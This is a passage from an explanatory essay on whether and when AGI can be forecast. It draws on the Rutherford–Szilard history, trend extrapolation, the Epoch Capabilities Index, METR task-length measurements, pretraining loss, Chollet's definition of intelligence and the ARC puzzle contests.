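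He expected further progress mainly because developers had already changed their methods twice. A model that only imitates human text can't be expected to do better than the people who wrote it. Training on people's ratings raises that limit to whatever people can recognise as good. Training on problems with checkable answers raises it again, to whatever developers can test, which includes performance well above the human level.

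At an earlier debate between Abram and Tsvi, someone compared this to whack-a-mole, because fixing one weakness only reveals another. Abram accepted the comparison because developers can try again when a fix fails. They also don't have to fix every weakness themselves, since models that become good enough at AI research can help with the rest. Tsvi agreed that models could speed up the search for ideas but doubted that they would more than double its pace. He said that most people never have an idea of the kind he meant, and that ten times as much free time would not give them ten such ideas. He put the chance that the companies' current work would lead to AGI by 2030 at under 4%.

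Some of their evidence is now out of date. Abram reported that when he asked models to prove a new theorem, their proofs usually assumed the conclusion. Models can now prove new theorems. Abram expected that to make such progress, models would at some point have to invent abstractions as they reasoned, while he took Tsvi to expect something more like memorising how to prove more and more theorems. The progress fits Abram's view better, but it doesn't settle their disagreement, because a proof can be new without containing a new concept.

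### Rutherford and Szilard

Nuclear energy shows how quickly a missing idea can turn up. On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine. He had good reasons to think so, because physicists at the time split atoms by firing particles at them, most particles missed, and the process used far more energy than it released.

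The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, then in London, read about the speech in *The Times*. Within weeks, and by the usual account the same day, he saw a way round the problem. If absorbing one neutron made an atom split and release two, those two could split two more atoms, releasing four, and so on. Eighty doublings would split about 10²⁴ atoms, or roughly half a kilogram of uranium.

Szilard didn't know which element would behave like this. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence that uranium atoms split, and on December 2, 1942, Enrico Fermi's team, which included Szilard, ran the first self-sustaining chain reaction in Chicago. Rutherford was wrong about atomic power, although he was right about the method he knew. But anyone who predicted in 1933 that the chain reaction would come in 1942 would have been guessing.

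By 1941, however, physicists had the main ideas, and a British committee estimated that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. The Americans tested one in July 1945, so the estimate was wrong by about a year and a half, but it rested on calculations about a known process. Deutsch would presumably say that AI is still where nuclear physics was in 1933. Abram's forecast makes more sense if AI is closer to where nuclear physics was in 1941. But knowing the main ideas doesn't guarantee a good forecast. Physicists have understood the basic process of nuclear fusion since the 1930s and have repeatedly been wrong about when it would power homes.

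### Predicting the rate without the ideas

Popper's logic rules out predicting the content of an idea, but not predicting how fast a field will advance. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for a decade. He later changed this to every two years, and the industry kept roughly to that pace for decades, even though Moore didn't know what the later inventions would be.

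Deutsch objects to extending a trend like this without a theory of its cause, and he would have a point if someone used Moore's success to date AGI. Chips improved through many inventions, and when one ran out, engineers could usually turn to another. The average pace of many inventions is much steadier than the timing of any particular one. Progress toward AGI may therefore be predictable if it depends on a long series of improvements that can substitute for each other, but if it depends on one of the best ideas ever, past progress is little help in predicting when somebody will have it.

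*Demis Hassabis on the link between AI for art and AI for science* (Albergotti, 2026) reports Hassabis's view that AI lacks true creativity, the ability to form a concept that does more than extrapolate from what people know. Albergotti describes what is needed as a missing algorithmic piece. Yet by October 2026 Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years. To justify that date, he would need a reason to think someone will find the missing piece by then, as well as evidence that today's systems are improving.

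### Why "not soon" is a forecast too

If we can't know when the needed ideas will come, we also can't know that they are far off. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, writes that we can't estimate how hard human-level intelligence will be to achieve because we don't know what the technology will look like. He then says that it will be out of reach for "a long, long time", but without an estimate of the difficulty, he has no support for that claim. Deutsch is more careful. In *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, he and Siskin say that AGI is inevitable, very hard to achieve, and shows no sign of being imminent. The last point describes the present evidence and doesn't show that AGI is far off, since there was also no sign of a nuclear chain reaction before September 1933.

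Tsvi's inference from uncertainty to a long wait has a similar weakness. Suppose someone knows only that AGI will take between one and 100 years. If every year is equally likely, the chance that it comes within ten years is about 9%. If the wait is as likely to be between one and ten years as between ten and 100, the chance is 50%. Both assumptions reflect great uncertainty, and uncertainty alone gives no reason to prefer the one that implies a longer wait.

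Deutsch's favourite example of a failed prophecy should make sceptics cautious. Zender recounts that in 1894 the physicist Albert Michelson said new discoveries were extremely unlikely ever to replace the fundamental laws of physics. Relativity and quantum theory followed within a few decades. Deutsch thinks people who try to see past the limits of current knowledge tend to be too pessimistic, because they can imagine the problems but not the solutions.

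Popper's argument rules out a forecast only if AGI needs a new idea. If existing ideas are enough, forecasters only need to estimate how much computing power, money and engineering AGI will take, and they can do so with the kind of conditional predictions that Popper allowed. Part of Abram's forecast was of this kind. He expected investment in computing to stop growing at its current pace by about 2030, and said that if superintelligence had not arrived by then, its chance of arriving in any later year would fall sharply. But a forecaster who relies on existing methods still has to show that they are enough, and the best evidence would be a record of models overcoming weaknesses that sceptics had called fundamental.

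## The case that step-by-step progress is closing the gap

Optimists think such a record already exists and that a few general methods produced it. Their explanation starts with how language models learn.

### Why prediction might produce concepts

During training, a language model's penalty at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The penalty is 0.01 for a probability of 99%, 0.69 for 50% and 3.0 for 5%. The average penalty on text the model hasn't seen is its loss, or log-perplexity. A model with a lower loss can compress text further, because tokens it gives a higher probability get shorter codes. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, therefore treats a language model as a compressor.

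General rules compress better than lists of cases. There are 810,000 ways to add one three-digit number to another. A model that memorised them would need an entry for each and would fail on any it had missed, while a model that had learned to add and carry would need only one short procedure. Similarly, the idea that a bridge joins two sides helps to predict sentences about rivers, teeth and loans. Such ideas become more useful as the text becomes more varied, and a model gains less from tricks that work on only one kind of puzzle.

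This argument gives a reason to expect abstraction but doesn't guarantee it. A shortcut that works throughout the training data lowers the loss as much as a real concept does, and a large model can memorise many cases.

A small program called CompressARC tests the idea without any training text. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) explains that the program starts with a random network of only 76,000 adjustable numbers and trains it on a single ARC puzzle, looking for the shortest description of that puzzle's grids. It solved 20% of the puzzles in one ARC-AGI-1 set, taking about 20 minutes on each. It had never seen any other puzzles, so it can't have remembered answers from them. But its designers built some useful assumptions into the network, such as treating all colours alike, so compression alone doesn't explain the result.

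Pachocki's evidence is that large models gained new abilities as their loss fell. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on a collection of OpenAI's own code and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason usefully in steps. When OpenAI upgraded to a model at about 0.76, it began producing groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems. Between 0.99 and 0.76, the typical probability that the models gave to the right token rose modestly, from about 37% to 47%.

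### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Models first learn to predict text, a stage called pretraining. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, developers give the model problems, score its attempts, and adjust it to make successful attempts more likely. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss doesn't reflect this second stage. A Chinese news report on his article, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives four OpenAI models' scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

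| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models were almost equally good at predicting text, but o1 and o3 had much more reinforcement learning and reasoned at length before answering. GPT-4.5 was the best predictor of the four, but it still scored well below o3. Pachocki's explanation is that pretraining creates abilities and later training draws them out. If he is right, a model that fails a test of abstraction may already have the necessary concepts and lack only practice in using them.

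Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to try an idea, check it and correct mistakes, though the extra length isn't always necessary. Chollet and colleagues compare a chain of reasoning to a program written in ordinary language. On one ARC puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000.

### How a revision loop works

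Developers can also build the trying and checking into software around the model. Chollet and colleagues call this a refinement loop and regard it as the main theme of AI progress in 2025. In the versions that Jeremy Berman and Eric Pang built for ARC puzzles, the loop runs roughly as follows:

1. A language model looks at the example pairs and proposes many possible rules. Berman's system writes them in English and Pang's writes them as Python code.
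2. The system applies each rule to the example inputs and compares the results with the correct outputs.
3. The model receives feedback on what went wrong and revises the rules.
4. The system repeats these steps until a rule gets every example right, and then applies that rule to the test grid.

In the puzzle whose answer was "keep the largest object", a model might first try "keep the object that touches the right-hand edge". This works on the first example, where the block of 5s touches that edge, but on the second it keeps two 1s instead of three 7s. With that feedback, the model might try "keep the largest object", which works on both examples. The highest-number rule would too, so a loop of guessing and checking can still stop at the wrong rule.

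Pang's system also builds a library of useful pieces of code to guide its search. This is a simple way of acquiring reusable concepts, something Copycat couldn't do.

The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, is a small neural network that revises its answers internally. It keeps a draft answer and separate notes, updates the notes several times, then uses them to improve the draft. It repeats this cycle up to 16 times. With seven million parameters, it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1.

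Loops also help large models. When a company called Poetiq built one around Gemini 3 Pro, the score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 31% to 54%, and the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31.

In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues concluded that developers could reliably automate a type of task without new science if the training data covered the relevant knowledge and there was a way to check the results. Optimists can point out that much of mathematics, programming and engineering meets both conditions. But Chollet and colleagues also argue that AGI still needs new ideas, such as a way to separate reasoning from knowledge, because people can reason well about things they know little about.

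### Extending a measured trend

Even if these methods work, a forecast requires some idea of how fast they are improving. Trend extrapolation extends a measured rate of progress into the future without a theory of what causes it. Farmer and Lafond tested this method on the costs of 53 technologies in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015). They repeatedly picked a past date, forecast later costs using only the data available by then, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

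In the simplest version of their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock. The shocks add up over time, so forecasts become less certain the further ahead they go:

```
forecast n years ahead  =  latest value + n × average yearly change
variance of the error   =  K² × (n + n²/m)

K = typical size of a yearly shock
m = number of past yearly changes in the data
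```

The first term in the brackets comes from future shocks, and the second from uncertainty about the true rate of change. The typical error five years ahead is about 2.6 times the size of a yearly shock with 15 years of data, and about 4.2 times with only two years. This difference matters for AI because many of its trends are recent.

Farmer and Lafond found that trends sometimes break, but not so often or so badly that forecasting becomes useless. The inflation-adjusted price of solar panels fell from about $1,910 per watt in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013. Coal prices showed no long-term trend over 150 years. Using the record of 53 technologies, they estimated only about a 5% chance that solar panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013. Expert opinion doesn't always do better. For several decades, experts underestimated the cost of American nuclear power by about a factor of three.

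These results partly answer Deutsch's objection to extending a trend without explaining it. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), compared simple time trends with a rule that ties falling costs to the total amount produced. That rule is closer to a causal explanation, but its forecasts were only slightly better. However, both tests used the dollar costs of things that already existed, and nobody has a comparable unit for progress towards AGI.

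### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, is the closest thing to a common unit. A single benchmark can't track AI for long, because models eventually get nearly everything right. The index links many benchmarks through the models tested on more than one. A statistical model gives each AI system a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, using the numbers that best reproduce the actual scores. Two systems never tested on the same benchmark can still be placed on the same scale using their results on others.

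The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Models without reasoning improved by six points a year. The record was 162.5 in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Epoch AI's November 11, 2026 newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, gives scores of 169 for GPT-6 Astra and 174 for Claude Fable 5.2.

Someone who extended the trend from June would have come close, but would have been too cautious:

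```
forecast for November 2026:  162.5 + 14 × 5/12  ≈  168
actual score:                                      174

forecast for November 2028:  174 + 14 × 2       =  202
at the older rate of 6 points a year:              186
at twice the current rate:                         230
```

A score of 202 would put the best model of late 2028 about as far ahead of Fable 5.2 as Fable 5.2 is ahead of o3, OpenAI's leading model in April 2025. That is a meaningful forecast, but not a forecast of AGI, because nobody knows what score AGI would have. If it were 190, the current trend would reach it around the end of 2027; if it were 250, in the spring of 2032. Epoch AI itself calls this kind of projection a "naive forecast". Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and neither number is tied to human ability. AGI may also need something the benchmarks don't test, in which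 case no score would be enough.

### How long a task AI can complete

The nonprofit METR uses a unit that is easier to interpret. As IEEE Spectrum explains, its researchers time people on a range of tasks and then find the task length at which a model succeeds about half the time. The tasks are mostly in software. According to *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, METR had to combine three sets of tasks to cover the range from one-second jobs to problems that take an expert eight hours.

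*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 could do tasks that take a programmer about 30 seconds, GPT-4 could do four-minute tasks, and GPT-5 could do three-hour tasks. It puts Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at 12 hours. METR originally estimated that task length doubled about every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons* reports that for recent models it doubled about every three and a half months, which is growth of more than tenfold a year.

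The 12-hour figure is very uncertain. METR's range is 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, leaving few that could show its limits. METR's latest update as of November 2026 was titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

### A sudden fall in pretraining loss

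Pretraining loss has no such ceiling problem yet, and it has recently fallen much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the figures OpenAI had published for its models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of between 0.68 and 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be. Starting from 0.76, a model would reach the middle of that range in about five months at the new rate, but in more than three years at the old one. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. So even a perfect forecast of the loss would leave out which abilities will appear,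 which is what people most want to know.

The faster rate may also not last. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. Pachocki likewise attributes most of the acceleration to long-term investments in research and computing, and a smaller part to AI automating the work. Other measures haven't shown a similar break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggested in December that models differ in how well they use extra output, so a model that predicts text better may not gain as much from longer reasoning.

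Progress seems to be accelerating at Anthropic too. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes METR's 11-week investigation of the company's internal data. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its AI on easily measured tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times). It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research, although Anthropic removed much of the evidence for this from the public report. If METR is right, AI progress is already contributing to further progress, as Abram expected.

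The blogger nostalgebraist offers a less dramatic explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up only once, so Anthropic may have started benefiting from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. A one-time speed-up would make the trend steeper once, whereas AI that keeps improving its own development could keep making it steeper.

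### Abilities that sceptics said were missing

Optimists also point to past predictions about AI's limits that they consider wrong. In January 2022, LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves with it. He said that no text explains this, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, could answer such questions correctly. Most of its training text dated from before September 2021, so it probably hadn't learned the answer from discussions of LeCun's remark. LeCun could reply that describing a push in words requires much less than a full model of the physical world, but he chose this example to show what a model trained on text couldn't learn.

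A second case comes from mathematics. In March 2025, Ivo Petrov and colleagues tested leading reasoning models on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of the problems' release. The contest requires full proofs. The models in the first round of testing scored below 5% on average, and the researchers concluded that language models were inadequate for rigorous mathematical reasoning. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which also requires full proofs.

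Neither gain required anyone to write out the missing concepts by hand, as Hofstadter and Mitchell had done for Copycat, so these examples are more relevant than Deep Blue's victory at chess. They suggest that a failure that looks like evidence of a missing idea can reflect too little training or too little time to reason.

### Selected examples and omitted abilities

Sceptics can object that optimists cherry-pick their examples. People remember the claims about AI's limits that proved wrong and forget the ones that still hold. A fairer test would check every item on a list of missing abilities written in advance. By that test the record is mixed. Of the six research problems in the previous section, models have made clear progress on generalisation but much less on continual learning.

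Optimists can answer that the Epoch index doesn't depend on a few memorable cases, since it includes weak models as well as strong ones. But researchers mostly choose benchmark tasks that software can grade. The index can keep rising while models completely lack an ability that no benchmark tests.

Progress seems to depend on the kind of test. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models arrived, but not on the fourth, which was based on unusual machine-learning problems. Models got only five attempts at those problems and no outside tools, and Epoch suggested that recent reinforcement learning hadn't focused on such conditions.

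Graded tasks can also make models look more useful than they are. A March 2026 entry in *Notes*, METR's list of shorter research updates, reports that software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed the automatic tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show the same problem on a larger scale. Real research is messier than a benchmark, and the length of the research tasks that OpenAI's models could complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than popular forecasts implied.

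*The latest AI scaling graph*, an article in Marcus's newsletter, objects to METR's use of the time a person needs as a measure of difficulty, because the tasks that are hard for people differ from those that are hard for machines. METR's experts took almost 24 hours to write one payment-processing program, while early language models struggled to count the r's in "strawberry", which takes a person a second or two. So a model that can do programming tasks that take people 12 hours can't necessarily do every task that looks easier.

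These objections weaken the predicted dates more than the claim of progress. Task length at OpenAI still grew, and a slower trend would reach the same point later. Once researchers notice a weakness, they can often build a test for it, and developers can then train models on similar problems. Models can also sometimes work around a missing ability. For example, a system that can't form long-term memories can keep notes in a file and read them later, as a person with amnesia might.

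But notes help only if the system can record the right information and later identify when it is relevant. In an unfamiliar situation, that requires the kind of abstraction that sceptics say is missing, and developers can't easily train this ability where nobody can check the results.

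## The case that the gap is real but can be measured

François Chollet agrees with the sceptics that AI still falls short of people on unfamiliar tasks, but he doesn't think the shortfall is mysterious. He thinks researchers have had trouble seeing it because they measure how well a system does a task, when they should measure how much it needed in order to learn the task.

### Buying skill

Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that developers can raise a system's skill at a fixed task by writing the necessary knowledge into the program or by giving it more training data. Neither makes the system better at learning something else. With enough data, even a crude program could play a video game well. It would store millions of situations with a good move for each, and in a new situation it would play the move stored for the most similar one.

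OpenAI trained a program called OpenAI Five on 45,000 years of play in the video game Dota 2, and it beat top human players. But it could play with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who weren't champions found within days how to beat it reliably.

### The formula

Chollet therefore defined intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills. Slightly simplified, his formula is:

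```
intelligence  =  average over tasks of   ω × θ × Σ prob(C) × GD / (P + E)

θ    the level of skill that counts as solving the task
ω    how much value we place on reaching that level
C    a course of training that gets the learner there
GD   generalisation difficulty
P    priors
E    experience
```

The sum covers every course of training that would succeed, weighted by its probability, so a learner that succeeds half the time gets about half the credit. The last three terms depend on the length of the shortest program that solves the task. Suppose that program is 1,000 bits long.

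- **Priors** are the share of the solution that the learner has at the start. If someone who could copy from the untrained learner would need only 800 more bits to write the solution, the priors are 0.2.
- **Experience** is the useful information that the learner receives in training and hasn't yet absorbed, as a share of the same 1,000 bits. Noise doesn't count, and neither does repetition of what the learner already knows. But if a slow learner needs to see the same thing ten times, all ten count.
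- **Generalisation difficulty** is the share of the solution that is still missing after combining the untrained learner with the shortest program that gets every training example right. If that program also works on the test, the difficulty is zero.

Chollet illustrates the last term with points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 is a "no" and 0.15 is a "yes". The shortest rule that fits is that positive numbers are "yes", but the next example, −0.1, is also a "yes". A longer program that stores both examples and copies the answer of the nearer one gets it right. Chollet concludes that the most compressed account of past data can leave out information needed for future cases. This is a problem for the argument that compression leads to concepts.

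Suppose two programs learn a card game to the same standard. For both, ω × θ is 1, success is certain, the generalisation difficulty is 0.5 and the priors are 0.2. Each practice game contains information that the learner hasn't yet absorbed, equal to 3% of the solution. One program needs ten games and the other needs 100.

```
fast learner:   E =  10 × 0.03 = 0.3      0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3)  =  1.00
slow learner:   E = 100 × 0.03 = 3.0      0.5 / (0.2 + 3.0)  ≈  0.16
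```

The two would perform equally well in a tournament, but by Chollet's measure the fast learner is about six times as intelligent at this task. A third program whose developers had written in the whole winning strategy would need no practice. It would score zero because its generalisation difficulty would be zero.

Nobody can calculate such scores for real systems because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that solves a task. Chollet offered the formula as a guide to designing tests. A fair comparison should match the starting knowledge of people and machines, set the same level of skill for both, and measure how much experience each needs to reach it.

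Chollet didn't present this as the only valid definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that this is all people ordinarily mean by the word. For example, Chollet's measure can rank a quick student above a slow one who ends up understanding the subject better.

### Two kinds of abstraction

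In his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet divides abstraction into two kinds. The first, which he calls value-centric abstraction, works by similarity. For example, someone who finds many beetles in the garden groups the ones that look alike, forms a rough picture of each type, and assigns a new beetle to the type it most resembles. Chollet thinks this kind of abstraction underlies perception and intuition. It is fast and approximate, and it needs many examples.

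The second kind, program-centric abstraction, involves finding an exact match in structure. A programmer might notice that two pieces of code perform the same steps on different data, and write one general version to replace both. Two examples can be enough to form this kind of abstraction. Chollet thinks it underlies reasoning and planning, and that people constantly combine it with the first kind. For example, a mathematician uses intuition to guess where a proof should go and exact steps to get there.

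Sorting lists and recognising handwritten digits show the difference. According to Chollet, a neural network needs a huge number of examples to learn to sort five numbers, still makes occasional mistakes, and needs retraining to sort ten. A few lines of ordinary code will sort a list of any length. But a programmer could write thousands of lines of rules about loops and strokes to recognise digits and still do worse than a simple network.

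Chollet expected scaling to supply only the first kind because of how networks learn. Training fits a smooth curve to the data. More data and a larger network make the curve fit more cases, but don't turn it into an exact procedure. The network is also fixed after training, so in Chollet's view it can retrieve what it has stored but can't assemble a new program for a new problem. His main evidence is that language models grew about 50,000-fold between 2019 and early 2025, while their scores on ARC-AGI-1 without extra reasoning rose only from 0% to about 10%.

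ARC scores jumped once models could search for an answer or keep learning during the test itself, which Chollet calls test-time adaptation. He accepted that OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from late 2024, showed genuine signs of being able to solve new problems. The scores also fit Pachocki's view that later training draws out abilities that pretraining created. Under either explanation, GPT-6 Astra builds symbolic models of unfamiliar games, so it is no longer true that AI has almost no program-centric abstraction.

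Chollet plans to combine the two kinds. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* describes a system in which a neural network suggests promising pieces of code from a shared library. A search then assembles them into a program for the problem, and useful new pieces go back into the library. Chollet co-founded the lab Ndea to build the system.

A small experiment supports the idea that the two kinds complement each other. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), present AlexNot, which searches for short programs and contains no neural network. It solved 13% of a public set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for about $0.000035 each. When they combined it with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 ARC Prize contest with 24%, the combined system scored 32% on the contest's leaderboard.

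### How much experience learning takes

DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of the video game StarCraft II after imitating human games and then playing 60,000 years' worth of games against itself. *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, an essay from November 2025, compares this with a professional who plays sixteen hours a day from birth to age 35, a deliberately generous estimate that comes to about 23 years of play. AlphaStar needed more than 2,500 times as much.

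The ratio for language is probably larger. Children receive between ten million and 100 million words during early development, according to *Baby Scale* (2026), while developers often train large language models on one trillion to ten trillion words, or 10,000 to a million times as many. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) warns that such comparisons are accurate only to an order of magnitude, because web pages differ from speech to a child, and children can also see, touch and ask questions.

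Researchers can remove the difference in quantity by training small models on about as many words as a child hears. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) found that models trained on 100 million words or fewer did not consistently reach the human level on any test of syntax, although they learned much of what they learned from the first ten million. In *Baby Scale*, which used recordings of individual children's surroundings, more data clearly improved a model's grammar but improved its grasp of meaning and knowledge of the world much less.

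Children also get better at learning. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, but an older child can pick up "ibex" on one trip to the zoo. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, measured this speed-up in 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese, using their parents' records of the words they said. In Frank's model, the odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to age raised to a power κ:

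```
κ = 1       a month of listening teaches as much at three as at one;
            doubling a child's age doubles the odds
κ = 10.6    doubling a child's age multiplies the odds by 2^10.6 ≈ 1,500
```

Frank's estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. Frank then trained copies of GPT-2 on up to 24 million words of speech to children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard, and found values around 1. This suggests the gap in efficiency widens as children grow, because they use the words they know to work out new ones. But GPT-2 is an old design, and Frank notes that models may pick up words quickly if developers train them specifically for this.

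The ARC contests give mixed evidence. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that people can attempt a puzzle without practice, whereas the 2025 winners needed hundreds of thousands of artificial examples to reach 24% on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC needed no practice puzzles but scored only about 4% on ARC-AGI-2. The Tiny Recursive Model scored 8%. In its review of the contest, ARC Prize (2025) concluded that raising accuracy on these puzzles was now mainly an engineering problem, but that matching human efficiency still required new ideas.

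Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, reached a similar conclusion about AI in general. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. He and Patel both expected a second student, who does well after 100 hours, to have the better career. This is an expert's judgement rather than a measurement, and it predates the models of 2026, but Sutskever helped build the systems that made scaling popular.

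Larger models learn more from the same data, so perhaps scaling could close the gap after all. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, tested this idea with the formula from DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022:

```
loss  =  constant  +  A / N^0.34  +  B / D^0.28

N = number of parameters      D = amount of training data
```

When developers balance parameters and data most efficiently, the formula's parameter term is about 0.8 times its data term. In an infinitely large model, the parameter term would vanish. The data term could then be 1.8 times as large for the same loss, which would cut the data needed by a factor of 1.8^(1/0.28), or about eight. Patel rounds this to ten and estimates that people are thousands to millions of times more efficient with data than models are. So if the formula holds, making the same kind of model bigger won't be enough to close the gap. But a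 better way of training would have a different formula, so this calculation doesn't rule one out.

### Do evolution and childhood count?

These comparisons may be unfair to the models. A person inherits the results of hundreds of millions of years of evolution and then spends years watching, handling and talking about the world. A model starts from random numbers, so its training may have to supply what a person gets from both evolution and experience.

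Childhood experience can't explain the whole difference. The AlphaStar comparison already counts 16 hours a day since birth as training for the human player, which is about as long as anyone is awake. Patel also argues that deaf people who rely on sign language and reading take in far fewer words than hearing people and are just as intelligent. This argument is weaker because signing is language too.

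Evolution is harder to set aside. Chollet replies that genes carry very little information, and can record only what affected survival and stayed the same for a very long time. The human genome fits in about 750 megabytes, while ten trillion words take up tens of terabytes.

However, even a little information could matter a lot if it specified a good way to learn. Chollet accepts this, and separates inherited knowledge, which a fair test has to match, from inherited ways of learning, which he counts as part of intelligence. If evolution found a better learning method, that would explain the gap without narrowing it. CTech reports that Sutskever similarly said people show "better machine learning, period", because they learn more efficiently even in areas such as coding, which evolution couldn't have prepared them for.

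Another way to narrow the gap is to train a model on the same data several times. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a reader objects that this helps developers who are short of data but is of little use for comparing models with people. People also go over old experiences, but they barely take in today's events while recalling yesterday's, so the replay doesn't add to their total input.

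### Does efficiency matter?

A more practical objection is that nobody needs an efficient learner if data and computing are cheap. Educating one person takes about 20 years, whereas a company can train a model once and spread the cost over millions of copies. Web Directions' *The data black hole at the center of AI* lists this point in its outline of Patel's argument. Patel also thinks that recent progress has come more from wider and better data than from more efficient learning, which would mean that AI has already come a long way with inefficient learning.

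This approach works best where data are plentiful or machines can generate them. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* points out that there are hardly any recordings of psychotherapy sessions or private business negotiations, and few videos of people using obscure factory equipment. Other data are too dangerous to collect. Chollet notes in his textbook that a network learning to walk through a city by trial and error would have to die thousands of times before it learned to avoid cars.

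Data can also go out of date. Some leading StarCraft players suspect that AlphaStar's results levelled off because opponents who played it repeatedly learned how to beat it, while AlphaStar learned nothing from those games. The essay's claim that language models have never produced a correct and novel idea is no longer true, but its point about missing data doesn't depend on it.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* describes a way around the data shortage. AI could become very good at AI research, where experiments run inside a data centre, and then invent a learning method as efficient as a person's. It would then need only as many examples of each job as a human trainee does, and companies could gather those within months. On this view, today's inefficiency is real but temporary. The argument depends on inefficient learners discovering an efficient way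 to learn, and Tsvi doubted that present methods could produce that kind of idea.

### Tests that are easy for people and hard for AI

Since nobody can calculate Chollet's formula, ARC Prize tracks the gap more simply, by finding tasks that ordinary people can do without training but the best AI can't. Its designers try the tasks on people to check that they are manageable, then publish them as a test. When AI catches up, they build the next test from tasks that are still easy for people and hard for AI. Chollet said in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create such tasks any more.

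One good test can establish that a gap exists, even if researchers disagree about what abstraction is. It can also show what kind of progress matters, as ARC-AGI-1 did when test-time adaptation raised scores that scaling had barely improved.

The method is less reliable when designers fail to find a new task, because they may have run out of ideas while the gap remains. They also need tasks that people can finish quickly and a computer can mark, which excludes most of what people do over months, such as running a school or developing a theory.

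We also can't predict a date for AGI from the size of the remaining gap. The next model might solve all the remaining tasks, or one of them might depend on an idea that nobody has had. Chollet's condition would not be met if AI could do almost every job but still failed at one odd thing that everyone finds easy. The original ARC set a much lower bar. Case and Danger point out that it was meant to detect the bare minimum of general problem-solving ability, so passing it was never supposed to mean that AGI had arrived.

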